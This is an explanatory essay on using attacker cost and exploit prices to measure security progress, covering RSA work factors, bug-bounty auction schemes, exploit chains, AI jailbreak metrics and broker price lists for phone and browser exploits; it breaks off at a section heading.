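# Attacker cost and exploit prices as measures of security progress

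## What attacker cost is and what would make it a good measure

Attacker cost is the money, time, skill and computing an attacker must spend to reach a stated goal against a stated system. Software makers and AI developers use it to gauge security. If an intrusion that once took a lone hacker a week now takes a paid team a year, the defence has presumably improved. People who use this measure cite the prices dealers advertise for iPhone attacks, prize money at hacking contests, the number of separate flaws an attack requires, or the hours testers need to get dangerous help out of an AI model. The approach comes from cryptography, where designers have long rated ciphers by the work needed to break them.

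Nobody can observe security directly. A system with no known break-ins may be strong, or nobody may have attacked it, or the people who got in may have kept quiet. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, recalls that Oracle advertised its products as "unbreakable", after which outsiders reported new flaws in them. Counting the flaws a maker has fixed is no better as a measure. Ozment (2004) points out in *Bug Auctions* that the count depends partly on how many people use the software. He imagines a firm that pays testers to search its product and fixes the four flaws they find. A larger rival, whose product nobody has searched, then advertises a count of zero and wins the customers.

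Even a long history of repairs can fail to show whether a program has become more secure. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that people go on finding flaws in a given program at a constant rate for years, which would mean that fixing them has barely reduced the number left. Ozment (2007), in *Vulnerability Discovery & Software Security*, found evidence of a falling rate in OpenBSD, a free operating system, but only by tracing eight years of flaws back to the dates when programmers introduced them. Ordinary buyers cannot do that. Like buyers of used cars who cannot tell a good car from a bad one, they refuse to pay extra for quality they cannot see, so makers have little reason to supply it.

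### The work factor in cryptography

Cryptographers can do better because the attacks they study are computations whose steps they can count. A system's work factor is the effort needed to break it with the best known attack. They usually state it as a power of two, so "74-bit security" means that an attacker needs roughly 2^74 operations.

RSA, an encryption scheme from 1977, shows both how exact such a figure can be and what its limits are. The owner of an RSA key multiplies two large secret prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the two primes, so anyone who can factor the product can read the messages. In 1991 the company RSA's inventors had founded published a list of such products and offered cash for factoring them (Hall, 2026, *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*). The prizes ended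 long ago, but people have kept factoring numbers on the list, and their results are the public record of the resources factoring takes.

That record stood at 829 bits from February 2020 until 3 September 2026, when the engineer Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number, according to *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (Gudipati, 2026), an entry in an online catalogue of primes. Emmanuel Thomé, who had helped set the 2020 record, told Hall that he would expect the larger number to take about three times as much computing. Sixteen days after Lu, Stephen Weis of the AI company Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with the company's model Claude and posted its two prime factors in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). Weis used a known method and had Claude adapt existing factoring software to run on GPUs, the chips that also train AI models. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the job took ten days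 and about 30 GPU-years. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) adds that the chips would otherwise have sat idle.

RSA itself did not get weaker between 2020 and 2026. The numbers on the list stayed the same, and the record rose because better tools arrived and someone chose to use them. Forecasts of the record have been poor for the same reason. *New record in the area of prime number decomposition of cryptographically important numbers*, the ScienceBlog announcement by the team that factored a 768-bit number in 2009, called it reasonable to expect 1024-bit keys to become similarly vulnerable within a decade. In 2026 the public record is still 128 bits short of 1024.

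Most RSA keys in use today have 2048 bits. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a site that tracks the records, estimates that factoring one takes about 3.5 × 10^10 times as much work as factoring the 896-bit number, assuming the attacker uses the same algorithm. That assumption matters a great deal, as another result from September 2026 showed. A team including Nadia Heninger of the University of California, San Diego, forged RSA signatures without factoring anything. A digital signature is a number that vouches for a message and that only the key's owner should be able to produce. The forgery on a 1024-bit key took 1,380 core-years (years of work by one processor core), spread over five months. As Schneier (2026) stresses in *New Attack Against RSA*, the underlying research dates from 2007 and only the implementation is new. For nineteen years, anyone who assumed that forging a signature took as much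 work as factoring the key overestimated the work an attacker needed, even though the better method had already been published.

The error is large. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, equates an 862-bit key with 74-bit security, meaning that factoring it takes about 2^74 operations. Slashdot's *There's a New Way to Break RSA Encryption* (2026), quoting the news site Ars Technica, says forging takes 2^65 operations for a 1024-bit key, 2^90 for 2048 bits and 2^119 for 4096. The two sources may count operations differently, but by these figures forging against the 1024-bit key takes hundreds of times fewer operations than factoring the 862-bit one. Heninger's team had used neither GPUs nor AI, and she expected both to lower the cost further. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that about six weeks later AI agents at Google DeepMind,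 working with cryptographers, had lowered the cost of forging and had also found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit keys. Keys of 2048 bits and more remained secure.

A work factor is an upper bound on the minimum work needed for an attack. For a fixed key, it can only fall, because known attacks remain known. It also depends on the attacker's goal, since recovering the key and forging a signature take different amounts of work.

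### Schechter's cost to break

Ordinary software has no such computation to count. A person looking for a flaw may find one in an afternoon or never. Schechter proposed letting people reveal the cost by selling what they find. He defines the cost to break a system as "the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability" in it. The expected cost includes failed attempts. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a success costs *c*/*p* on average, so if attempts cost $5,000 each and one in ten succeeds, the cost is $50,000.

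When someone accepts an offer to buy an exploit, the price puts an upper bound on attacker cost. Suppose a firm offers money for a flaw in a competitor's product, together with code that exploits it, and somebody sells for $100. A criminal could have bought them from the same seller at that price, so breaking the product costs at most $100.

To establish the lower bound, the firm offers, say, $250 for every new flaw in its own product, repairs each one, and continues until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another flaw for less than $250 would profit by reporting it. If nobody does, Schechter argues, the cost to break must be at least $250, and the firm can claim its product is safer. The claim lapses once the competitor repairs the flaw, so he adds a trusted third party who confirms the purchase and keeps the details from the competitor. He cites the RSA prize list as a precedent and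 regards its rewards of up to $200,000 as a lower bound on the cost of breaking the scheme.

The bound from a sale is more reliable than the bound from an unclaimed reward, because a sale shows that somebody had the flaw and accepted the money. A reward may go unclaimed even if a flaw could be found for less. People with the right skills may not have heard of the offer, may have had better-paid work, or may have found a flaw and preferred to use it. Statisticians call such a result censored, because the test ended before the event it was meant to record. A censored result gives a lower bound on the cost, and only for the kind of people who tried.

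### Ozment's bug auction

A firm that sets a fixed reward above the true cost also overpays for every flaw. Schechter therefore suggested a reward that starts low and rises until a seller accepts it, which is a Dutch auction in reverse. Ozment analysed the scheme as an auction with one buyer and many sellers.

In his example, the producer gives test copies to outsiders and offers a reward that starts at $100 and grows by $1 an hour. (Ozment writes "a day", but his sums use hours.) A security flaw earns the full reward and a minor defect earns a tenth of it. After ten hours, a tester reports a minor defect and receives $11, and the reward resets to $100. Two months later, the reward has reached $436 after 14 days without a report, which the producer takes as a sign that the product is ready to sell. After the launch, the producer publicly guarantees a starting reward of $250, now for security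 flaws only. When the reward reaches $1,018 after 32 days without a report, the company issues a press release.

A tester who has found a flaw can earn more by waiting, but risks someone else reporting it first. The tester with the lowest cost can therefore wait until the reward nears the second-lowest cost, when a competitor would find it worthwhile to report the flaw. This means the sale price tracks the second-lowest cost among the people searching, which may be well above the lowest when few are searching. Ozment also considered sealed bids and ordinary rising-bid auctions, but preferred this format because there is always an open offer, so anyone who comes across a flaw on the black market can claim the reward immediately.

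Ozment acknowledges that people could abuse the scheme in several ways. A tester can report a flaw, collect the reward, and then sell the same flaw to criminals, who can use it until the repair comes out. He proposes withholding part of the reward if attacks appear before the repair does, but admits that this does not solve the problem. An engineer inside the company can plant flaws for an accomplice to report. Testers can agree to wait for a higher reward. The company itself can report a planted flaw through a front man to reset a reward that has grown uncomfortably large.

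Beyond these abuses, he lists five problems he calls fundamental. The scheme is expensive, since a standing offer of $20,000 could be ruinous in the weeks after a launch, when customers start using the product in ways no tester anticipated. Every repair it prompts makes the product look worse to buyers who count repairs. The company starts paying for reports that volunteers used to send for free. Test copies may be pirated. And if Rescorla is right that the rate of discovery is constant, finding more bugs may not make the product any safer.

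The expense of rewards is the most serious problem for measurement. A company can afford to offer only a small fraction of what its customers' data is worth, and Ozment accepts that a flaw will never reach the company if it sells for more on the black market or if its finder would rather exploit it himself. An unclaimed reward of $1,018 is therefore decent evidence about hobbyists and students but almost none about an intelligence service. In his 2007 dissertation, Ozment still makes the best case for using the price as a measure, arguing that a high reward attracts more searchers, so a reward that stays high has gone unclaimed despite more searching. He also warns that a new tool or type of flaw can quickly make any such estimate obsolete.

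### Exploits, chains and jailbreaks

A flaw is a mistake in a system, and an exploit is the working code or procedure that uses a flaw to take control of the system. An attacker often needs more than one exploit. Suppose an attacker wants the messages on a phone and persuades its owner to open a web page. A flaw in the browser lets the attacker run code, but the browser handles the page inside a sandbox, a barrier that confines a program, so the attacker controls that one program and little else. The attacker needs another exploit to get out of the sandbox, and may need a third to take over the operating system. Exploits used in sequence form an exploit chain, and a full chain gives the attacker complete control of the device. A zero-click attack works without the owner opening or tapping anything.

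Sandboxes are one reason security engineers like to talk about cost, and mitigations are another. A mitigation is a defence that makes flaws harder to exploit without removing them. A good one can double the work of attacking without changing the number of flaws, so counting flaws would not show the improvement.

A zero-day is a flaw that people use or trade before the maker has issued a fix. An N-day is a flaw that attackers target after the fix is public, relying on users who have not installed it. Time-to-exploit is the number of days from the fix to the first known attack, and it is negative if the attack came first. People who find zero-days sell them mainly to the maker or to exploit brokers. The maker may pay a bug bounty, which is a reward for reporting the flaw so that it can be fixed. Exploit brokers resell zero-days, mostly to governments, and some publish price lists. A bounty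 and a broker's price for the same flaw pay for different things, because the maker wants to fix the flaw while the broker's client needs it to remain unfixed.

The equivalent of an exploit for AI models is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block, such as instructions for making a weapon. Some jailbreaks work for a single question, but a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a given area, so the attacker only has to find it once. Testers report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests on which an attack gets a harmful answer. They sometimes also report the time-to-jailbreak, which is the number of hours a specified attacker needs to find a jailbreak of a specified quality.

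### Four quantities that go by one name

"The cost of an attack" can mean what the attack costs to make, what it sells for, how long it takes, or what it costs per victim. Any one of these can easily change without the others.

The cost of making an attack is what the attacker spends on wages, equipment and computing, including on attempts that fail. An exploit's market price can differ from this cost. A user who finds a flaw by accident has spent nothing but can still sell it at the going rate. A second government bidding for an exploit can raise its price even when the product being attacked hasn't changed.

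Elapsed time also differs from the amount of computing. Weis used thirty GPU-years in ten days, the equivalent of running about 1,100 chips at once. With a tenth as many chips, the job would have taken about a hundred days and roughly the same amount of computing. The amount of money is uncertain too. Renting the chips at an assumed $2 an hour would have cost about $525,000, but someone with access to idle chips would spend far less. Anyone quoting a single figure for breaking an 896-bit key has to say which measure they mean and for which attacker.

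Whether an attack is profitable depends on its cost per victim. Schechter suggests that a system costing $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100, but adds in a footnote that this fails if the thief can spread the cost over ten or more thefts. In general, if an exploit costs *F* to develop and *m* to use on each target, then attacking *n* victims costs *F*/*n* + *m* per victim. For example, if a phone exploit costs $1 million to develop and $50 to use on each target, attacking ten people costs $100,050 each, which only a spy agency would pay. Attacking a hundred thousand people costs $60 each, which is low enough to interest ordinary criminals, even though the phone is just as hard to break.

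### Four tests

A defender who cites attacker cost as a sign of progress is claiming that it rose because the defence got better. Four questions help to judge such a claim. RSA is a useful case to try them on first, because its figures are cleaner than those of any later case.

1. *Does the measure rise when only the defence improves?* For RSA it does. Doubling a key from 1024 to 2048 bits raises the work of forging a signature from 2^65 to 2^90 operations, a factor of about 34 million, and nothing else has to change. A bug bounty can fail this test outright, because the company chooses the amount and may leave it alone for years while the product improves.

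2. *Does it stay still when only demand or the attackers' tools change?* Anything other than the strength of the defence that moves the measure is a confound. The factoring record fails here, having gone from 829 to 896 bits while the keys stayed the same. Better tools do make a system less safe in practice, so a fall in cost is real news for whoever relies on it. It is still no verdict on the defenders' work, and a price that rises because more buyers have turned up is no credit to them either.

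3. *Can it be compared across systems?* Bits of security allow this up to a point: Cook can set an 862-bit RSA key beside a conventional cipher with a 74-bit key. The comparison works because the goal and the unit are the same on both sides. Schechter and Ozment hoped that dollars would do the same job for software. A dollar figure for one browser flaw and a dollar figure for a full chain on a phone share a unit, but they buy different amounts of control.

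4. *Does it predict harm?* A low cost need not mean much harm. The RSA forgery is within reach of a university cluster, yet it works only on signatures without padding, the extra formatting that RSA signatures normally carry, and Schneier notes that people do not generally use RSA that way. A high cost need not mean safety, because an attacker who cannot afford to factor a key may be able to steal it from a badly protected server, or trick an employee into handing it over. The cost of one route into a system predicts harm only where the other routes cost at least as much and the prize is worth less than the cheapest of them.

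## Published prices for iPhone, Android and Chrome exploits

People who say that phones have become harder to attack often point to the prices exploit brokers advertise. In November 2015 the American broker Zerodium offered up to $500,000 for an exploit that takes over an iPhone. By 2024 Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, was offering up to $7 million. If price were a direct measure of difficulty, this increase would mean that iPhones became fourteen times harder to break into in nine years.

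Chaouki Bekrar, who had founded the French exploit firm Vupen, started Zerodium in 2015. It became the first broker to publish a full price list. According to ForkLog's *The zero-day market*, its clients were mainly intelligence services and police forces in NATO countries. Zerodium took its website down in January 2025. Crowdfense has advertised prices since 2018. Operation Zero, a Russian firm, launched in 2021 and sells to buyers outside NATO. Apple competes with all of them for the same vulnerabilities through its bug bounty.

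### What the buyers have offered

Zerodium's iPhone price fluctuated in its first year. SecurityWeek reported in 2015 that one team had won a special offer of up to $1 million for breaking iOS 9, twice the regular rate. After Apple released iOS 10 in 2016, The Hacker News reported that the price had risen to $1.5 million. Apple's own invitation-only bounty paid at most $200,000. Wccftech reported that Zerodium raised its Chrome price in 2017. Zerodium revised its phone prices twice in 2019, in January (SecurityWeek, *Zerodium Offers $2 Million for iOS Hacks*) and in September (Kovacs, *Zerodium Offers Up to $2.5 Million for Android Exploits*).

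Crowdfense's prices come from its own 2018 press release, a 9to5Mac comparison of its 2019 and 2024 prices, and a copy of its early 2026 list in TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*, a study by the security company Trend Micro. *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits* (Paganini, 2023) quotes Operation Zero's announcement. Apple's latest figure comes from Schneier on Security's *Apple’s Bug Bounty Program* (2025). Only *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) fills the remaining gaps, and because it is an unsigned compilation, it is less trustworthy where no other source supports it.

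| Date | Buyer | iPhone | Android | Chrome | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2015 | Zerodium | $500,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 | SecurityWeek; *Confirmed Historical Prices* |
| 2016 | Zerodium | $1.5M | – | – | The Hacker News |
| 2016 | Apple | $200,000 | | | The Hacker News |
| 2017 | Zerodium | $1.5M zero-click | – | $150,000 | Wccftech |
| 2018 | Crowdfense | $500,000–$3M for any full chain | same | same | Crowdfense |
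| Jan 2019 | Zerodium | $2M zero-click, $1.5M one-click | – | $500,000 | SecurityWeek |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | $3M | $3M | $1.5M (Windows) | 9to5Mac; *Confirmed Historical Prices* |
| Sept 2019 | Zerodium | $2M zero-click, $1M one-click | $2.5M zero-click | – | Kovacs |
| Sept 2023 | Operation Zero | $200,000–$20M | same | – | Paganini |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $5M–$7M | up to $5M | up to $3M | 9to5Mac |
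| 2024 | Apple | up to $2M | | | 9to5Mac |
| Aug 2025 | Operation Zero | $2.5M | $2.5M | – | *Confirmed Historical Prices* |
| Oct 2025 | Apple | $2M before bonuses | | | Schneier on Security |
| Early 2026 | Crowdfense | $5M–$7M zero-click | $5M zero-click | $2M–$3M on phones, $1.5M on desktops | TrendAI |

Apple said in October 2025 that it was doubling its top award to $2 million, so the $2 million maximum of 2024 presumably included bonuses. Zerodium's last known price list still offered $2 million for iPhone exploits, $2.5 million for Android and $500,000 for Chrome. The latest prices in these sources are from May 2026, when ForkLog found Crowdfense offering up to $7 million for iPhone exploits and up to $5 million for Android.

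### What a seller has to deliver

These offers are for different kinds of exploit. Zerodium's $2 million was for a zero-click iPhone chain with persistence, which means the attacker keeps control after the phone restarts. Zerodium paid less for a one-click attack, in which the owner has to tap a link. It said on its programme page that the amount also depended on the exploit's reliability, the versions and devices it covered, the mitigations it bypassed, and whether the attacked program kept running afterwards. The published ranges were "for information only" and applied to exploits that met Zerodium's highest requirements.

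Crowdfense also wants exclusivity. SecurityWeek reported that Crowdfense's 2019 terms covered previously unreported full chains that the seller would sell to no one else. Zapparoli Manzoni estimates in *Shaping the future 0-day market*, his slides on Crowdfense's business, that at most 5% of submissions are usable by clients in the field. The firm scores each exploit on whether it works more than 80% of the time, how long it will probably last before a fix, and whether a customer has already shown interest.

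Apple pays its top award for exploit chains that could do what commercial spyware does. It pays bonuses for flaws in test versions of its software and for defeating Lockdown Mode, an optional setting with extra protections. Someone who reports a flaw to Apple gives up its secrecy, because Apple will repair it.

A change in what buyers require can create a false trend in prices. Wccftech's 2017 figure of $150,000 was for running code in Chrome. The January 2019 price was more than three times as high, at $500,000, but it was for Chrome on an Android phone and also required escaping the sandbox and gaining higher privileges on the system. When the exploits look more alike, the trend can disappear. *Confirmed Historical Prices* lists a Crowdfense offer of up to $1.5 million for Chrome on Windows in 2019, and TrendAI found $1.5 million for desktop Chrome on the 2026 list.

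### The case that higher prices show stronger phones

Some buyers also make this case. When Zerodium raised its Android price in 2019, Bekrar credited the security teams at Google and Samsung. Security Affairs quotes him saying that full Android chains had become "very hard and time consuming" to develop. A broker gains nothing by flattering Google, and Bekrar saw more exploits than almost anyone outside an intelligence service.

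In Dark Reading's *Bug Bounty Awards Climb as Software Security Improves*, CrowdStrike co-founder Dmitri Alperovitch similarly attributed the high price of iPhone exploits to their scarcity. He said that twenty years earlier a first-year student could find an exploit in a couple of hours, but that finding one was now "a permanent and full-time job". Zapparoli Manzoni likewise thinks the age of the "lone wolves" is nearly over, because some targets now take large groups to break. Schneier on Security's *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising* concluded from Zerodium's January 2019 list that "reliably compromising these targets is becoming increasingly hard". More recently, Vlcek called the price signals "unmistakable" in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, arguing that brokers would not be offering $9 million for a phone exploit chain if AI had made discovery cheap.

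Sandboxes and mitigations plausibly raise exploit prices because they force attackers to build exploit chains, which requires salaried teams. A broker who pays less than a chain costs to build will eventually stop receiving them.

Vlcek's version is the weakest, because the $9 million dates from Crowdfense's 2024 programme, as SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* reported. It is therefore little evidence of how newer AI models have affected costs. The others are better placed to know, but they tend to name two causes at once. Schneier on Security mentions growing demand and growing difficulty in the same sentence. In 2017, Bekrar told Wccftech that exploits for messaging apps were expensive because demand was high and because the apps exposed little code to attack.

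### How one new buyer can triple the price

Suppose one team can build a working iPhone exploit chain each year for $300,000 and sells it to a single buyer. Two agencies want it, and the first would pay up to $5 million and the second up to $1 million. The first only has to outbid the second, so the chain sells for about $1 million. If a third agency willing to pay up to $3 million joins the bidding, the first agency still wins but pays about $3 million, so the price triples even though the team still spends $300,000.

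If the third agency drops out again and Apple improves the phone until a chain costs $900,000 to build, the attacker's cost has tripled. The chain still sells for about $1 million, because the bidding hasn't changed and the team still makes a profit at that price. The price therefore doesn't reflect how much harder the phone has become to exploit.

Supply and demand both move a price, so you can't tell from the price alone which of them changed. Economists call this an identification problem. In the long run, a profit of $2.7 million should attract other teams to build chains, and competition should push the price down towards cost. That is the best reason to expect exploit prices to follow difficulty eventually, but it may take years if the work needs rare skills and most submissions are unusable.

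New buyers do enter the market. In 2016, less than a week after Apple announced its bounty, the firm Exodus Intelligence offered $500,000 for remote iPhone exploits, ten times what Apple was offering for the same level of access, according to eWeek's *Bug Bounties Spike as Software Firms, Researchers Compete for Flaws*. The offer only matched Zerodium's regular price at the time, but it gave sellers a second broker. eWeek's *Demand for Zero-Day Flaws Drives Bug Bounties to Exceed $1 Million* attributed Zerodium's 2015 prize to a pool of clients interested in paying. According to *What Is a Bug Worth?* (2026), an essay adapted from a talk by the exploit developer Mark Dowd, the same flaw can be worth almost nothing or millions, depending on who can use it.

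Sales figures would help separate the two causes. If prices rise while brokers buy fewer exploits, the exploits have probably become harder to make. If prices and purchases rise together, extra demand is the more likely cause. Brokers publish prices but very rarely say how many exploits they bought. They also seldom say whether anyone accepted an offer, so a listed price gives neither of Schechter's bounds on the cost.

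### Operation Zero's $20 million

In September 2023 Operation Zero announced that it was raising its top payouts and would pay up to $20 million for iPhone and Android exploit chains. The size of the increase is unclear. SecurityWeek's *Russian Zero-Day Acquisition Firm Offers $20 Million for Android, iOS Exploits* described it as a rise from $200,000. But the announcement, as quoted by Paganini, offers "From $200,000 up to $20,000,000" for anything from a single component to a full chain, so $200,000 looks like the bottom of the new range. *Confirmed Historical Prices* also gives $200,000 as the firm's earlier maximum, but it cites SecurityWeek among its sources and may have taken the figure from there.

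Operation Zero gave "high demand on the market" as its reason and did not mention stronger phones. At the time, Zerodium was advertising up to $2.5 million and Crowdfense up to $3 million for attacks on the same two kinds of phone, so Operation Zero's top offer was roughly seven or eight times as high. Its chief executive, Sergey Zelenyuk, suggested that both rivals were really paying more and hadn't updated their lists. If he was right, the published prices were years out of date; otherwise, the Russian buyer was paying far more than its competitors. Neither possibility would show that iPhones had become harder to attack.

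*Confirmed Historical Prices* reports that Zelenyuk had revised the figure to $2.5 million by August 2025. If that is correct, the top price fell by seven-eighths in two years, but iPhones are very unlikely to have become eight times easier to break into in that time.

### Android overtakes the iPhone in 2019

In September 2019 Zerodium offered $2.5 million for a zero-click Android chain with persistence and $2 million for the equivalent on an iPhone, the first time it had priced Android higher. CERT-EU, the computer security team of the EU institutions, wrote in *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019) that Android's security was possibly overtaking that of iOS. It also mentioned that attackers might not yet have broken Android 10, released that month, and cited Bekrar's remark that iPhone exploits had become plentiful.

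The Hacker News' *Exploit Reseller Offering Up To $2.5 Million For Android Zero-Days* (2019) discusses the same two explanations, more demand or a harder target, and describes the second as unlikely. The disagreement can't be settled from the price alone.

CERT-EU also wrongly reported that the going rate for an iPhone exploit had dropped by $500,000 to $2 million. Kovacs shows that the zero-click price stayed at $2 million, while the one-click price fell from $1.5 million to $1 million, where it had been before Zerodium raised it in January. An analyst who followed only one-click prices would have concluded that iPhone security had improved by half and then lost the whole gain within eight months, even though zero-click prices showed a lasting improvement.

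Crowdfense offered the same $3 million for iPhone and Android exploits in 2019, but by 2024 it was offering more for iPhone exploits. Brokers differ on which phone's exploits they price higher, and the phones carried by the people their clients want to follow affect what they will pay.

### Zerodium stops buying in 2020

In May 2020, eight months after the Android announcement, Zerodium said it would stop buying Safari exploits, sandbox escapes and privilege-escalation exploits for the iPhone for two or three months because it had received too many. SecurityWeek reported that the firm also expected prices to fall for one-click exploit chains without persistence. Bekrar told CyberScoop that supply and demand drive the market, and that a surge in the supply of exploits for a product means its security is getting worse.

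This is better evidence than the two earlier episodes because Zerodium disclosed something about quantity. The increase in exploits and the expected fall in price could mean that iPhones had become easier to attack, that Zerodium's higher 2019 prices had drawn more people into iPhone research, or that its clients already had all the exploits they could use. Whatever the cause, the oversupply was large enough that Zerodium turned sellers away.

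Zerodium offered $2 million for a zero-click iPhone chain both before the pause and on its last known list, so someone who tracked only the top price would have concluded that the phone was as secure as the year before. Yet Bekrar said that only persistence and pointer authentication, a mitigation that detects tampering with memory addresses, kept iPhone security from "going to zero".

### Sanctions, export rules and the Chinese list

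Government restrictions on who may trade exploits also affect prices. In February 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on Operation Zero and Zelenyuk. ForkLog reports that the case centred on a supplier who had stolen exploits from an American defence contractor. Sanctions make it riskier to sell to a listed broker, so that broker may have to pay more for the same exploit. They can also lower prices elsewhere, because sellers who obey the law have one fewer bidder. Export controls similarly reduce the number of possible buyers. Crowdfense says it follows them, and ForkLog describes Crowdfense's customers as the governments of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and their allies.

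According to TrendAI, Chinese regulations from 2024 require people to report flaws to the state within 24 or 48 hours, depending on severity. Trend Micro's researchers think this in effect nationalises the discovery of flaws and gives state-aligned hackers a steady supply of cheap exploits. Chinese programmes that openly bought exploits have mostly disappeared from public view, but the researchers found archived prices from one, the Nvwa Project. It paid 50,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $7,000 to $28,000) for an exploit that runs code on an edge device, which is a firewall, router or remote-access gateway between an organisation's network and the internet.

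Crowdfense advertises $50,000 to $100,000 for exploits in the same class of equipment. Its price for an exploit in a Cisco or Fortinet firewall is $100,000, about four to fourteen times what Nvwa paid. The Nvwa prices are older and may have covered cheaper models, but a Fortinet firewall is the same product in Shanghai and Dubai. A gap this large most likely comes from differences between the buyers and in the choices open to the sellers.

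### Inflation and the joined-up chart

Inflation explains little of the long-term rise in exploit prices. US consumer prices rose by roughly a third between 2015 and 2024, while the best iPhone offer on a Western-facing list rose fourteenfold. Inflation matters more when an offer stays the same for years. Zerodium's January 2019 offer of $2 million was worth only about $1.6 million in 2019 dollars by 2024, so a chart of unadjusted prices shows a flat line even though the offer's real value fell by nearly a fifth.

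Joining one broker's prices to another's distorts the trend more. Zerodium's iPhone offer quadrupled between 2015 and January 2019 and then stopped rising. The later rise to $7 million appears only after switching to Crowdfense's prices, which were already higher than Zerodium's in 2019. *Confirmed Historical Prices* makes this switch in its table of trends. On Crowdfense's list alone, the iPhone price rose from $3 million in 2019 to between $5 million and $7 million in 2024, or by roughly 35% to 90% after inflation. That is a substantial increase, but much less than the fourteenfold rise produced by combining the two brokers' prices.

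The price of one exploit can also understate what an attacker spends over time. 9to5Mac relays the explanation that prices rose partly because Apple and Google now repair flaws faster. Zapparoli Manzoni said a phone exploit typically lasts three to six months. A $6 million chain costs $1 million a month if it lasts six months and $2 million a month if it lasts three. Faster repairs can therefore double the cost of maintaining access to a phone even if the price of a chain stays the same.

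### Price lists as advertising

Brokers publish price lists to attract sellers, which is how SecurityWeek interpreted Zerodium's first list in 2015. Zerodium's own page claimed "the highest rewards in the market", and Crowdfense launched its 2018 programme by promising payouts "that have never been seen before". A high price earns free press coverage, and the broker has to pay it only if someone delivers a perfect exploit. Max Smeets, a researcher who studies the trade, told Tech Monitor that brokers have "beautiful price lists" but that it is hard to know what they actually pay. The few completed sales on record, covered in the next section, were far below the headline offers.

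Some exploits are not sold at a list price. The Russian news report *Уязвимость в iPhone нашли не для того, чтобы закрыть* (Antipov, July 2026) described an iPhone flaw whose finders did not tell Apple and wanted to lease it out. A rent paid by several customers can't be compared with a one-off price for exclusive ownership.

Apple's bounty is no better as a measure of security progress, because Apple sets the amount itself. The top award rose from $200,000 in 2016 to $2 million in 2025, mainly because Apple was willing to spend more to compete with brokers and spyware makers.

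### Which comparisons hold up

Comparing prices on one list on one date avoids several of these problems, because the broker, year, currency and sanctions are the same. In September 2019, Zerodium's list offered $2 million for a persistent zero-click iPhone chain and $1 million for one that required the owner to tap something. Zero-click chains were probably scarcer relative to demand, but the price difference doesn't mean they were twice as hard to build, because clients will also pay extra for an attack that doesn't depend on the victim's mistake.

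Comparing prices between products is riskier, even on a single list. Crowdfense offers $1.5 million for a full chain against desktop Chrome and $300,000 for one against Firefox. Chrome may be harder to break, but an exploit for it also reaches more targets because far more people use it. Zerodium said that its payouts depended on a product's popularity as well as its security.

Prices are the strongest evidence of how hard a product is to break into when demand should push them the other way. A phone exploit gives a spy access to one person's phone at a time, whereas a firewall exploit can open an organisation's entire network. TrendAI calculates that a $100,000 exploit for Ivanti gateways, of which about 33,000 are in use, costs $1,000 per victim if it gets the attacker into just 100 of them. State-backed hackers have used such exploits repeatedly, so they plainly want them. Yet Crowdfense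 offers at most $100,000 for an exploit for any firewall or router it prices, and at least $5 million for a zero-click attack on an iPhone. TrendAI attributes the difference partly to demand and partly to firewall flaws being easier to find and exploit. The fifty-fold gap is decent evidence that iPhones are harder to break into than firewalls, though it can't show that they are fifty times harder.

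## What buyers have actually paid for exploits

An exploit can have three prices: the offer a broker advertises, the price a seller asks, and the amount a buyer actually pays, which may match neither. Brokers' lists contain only offers, while asking prices appear in sellers' catalogues and on criminal forums. Records of completed sales are rare because both sides want secrecy, and most of the known ones became public through a hack or a court case.

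Prices for the same exploit can differ widely. According to *Confirmed Historical Prices*, one US agency offered the American researcher Charlie Miller $10,000 for a Linux exploit. Another offered $80,000 if it worked on a particular version of Linux, and eventually paid $50,000 without that condition.

### Hacking Team's purchases

Hacking Team was an Italian company that sold spyware to governments. In 2015 someone broke into its systems, and its email archive became public. Tsyrklevich (2015), in *Hacking Team*, used the emails to reconstruct the company's dealings with exploit sellers.

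Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian freelancer, sold Hacking Team three exploits for Flash, Adobe's browser plug-in for video and animation. He charged $45,000 in October 2013, $40,000 in January 2014 and $39,000 in April 2015. Hacking Team paid in instalments, which would stop if Adobe fixed the flaw. Adobe fixed the third flaw within a month, and Toropov supplied a fourth exploit free. The sales were non-exclusive, so he could sell the same exploits to other customers. He charged about three times as much for exclusive rights, or about $135,000 for an exploit otherwise priced at $45,000.

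Sellers often accepted less than they asked. The broker Netragard asked $100,000 for an Adobe Reader exploit and accepted $80,500. Another broker cut its price for a Windows exploit from $150,000 to $95,000, but the talks lapsed and it still listed the exploit in later catalogues. *Confirmed Historical Prices* nonetheless counts this as a completed sale at $95,000.

The emails also give some idea of what exploits cost to make. In August 2014 Hacking Team hired Eugene Ching, a researcher in Singapore, for about $60,000 a year. He already had a prototype Windows exploit, and by April 2015 he had turned it into one that could escape browser sandboxes, earning a bonus of about $20,000. Eight months' pay plus the bonus comes to roughly $60,000, compared with the $95,000 the broker wanted for an exploit of the same general type. Hacking Team also paid an Italian researcher €3,500 a month to look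 for browser flaws but apparently never got a working exploit from his results, a kind of failure that sales records leave out.

Hacking Team was a second-tier buyer because many sellers dealt only with governments. Netragard's owner told Hacking Team that exclusive rights to an iPhone exploit could cost more than a million dollars. Tsyrklevich first read "$1/2MM" in the emails as half a million dollars, then corrected that reading to one or two million.

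### The San Bernardino iPhone

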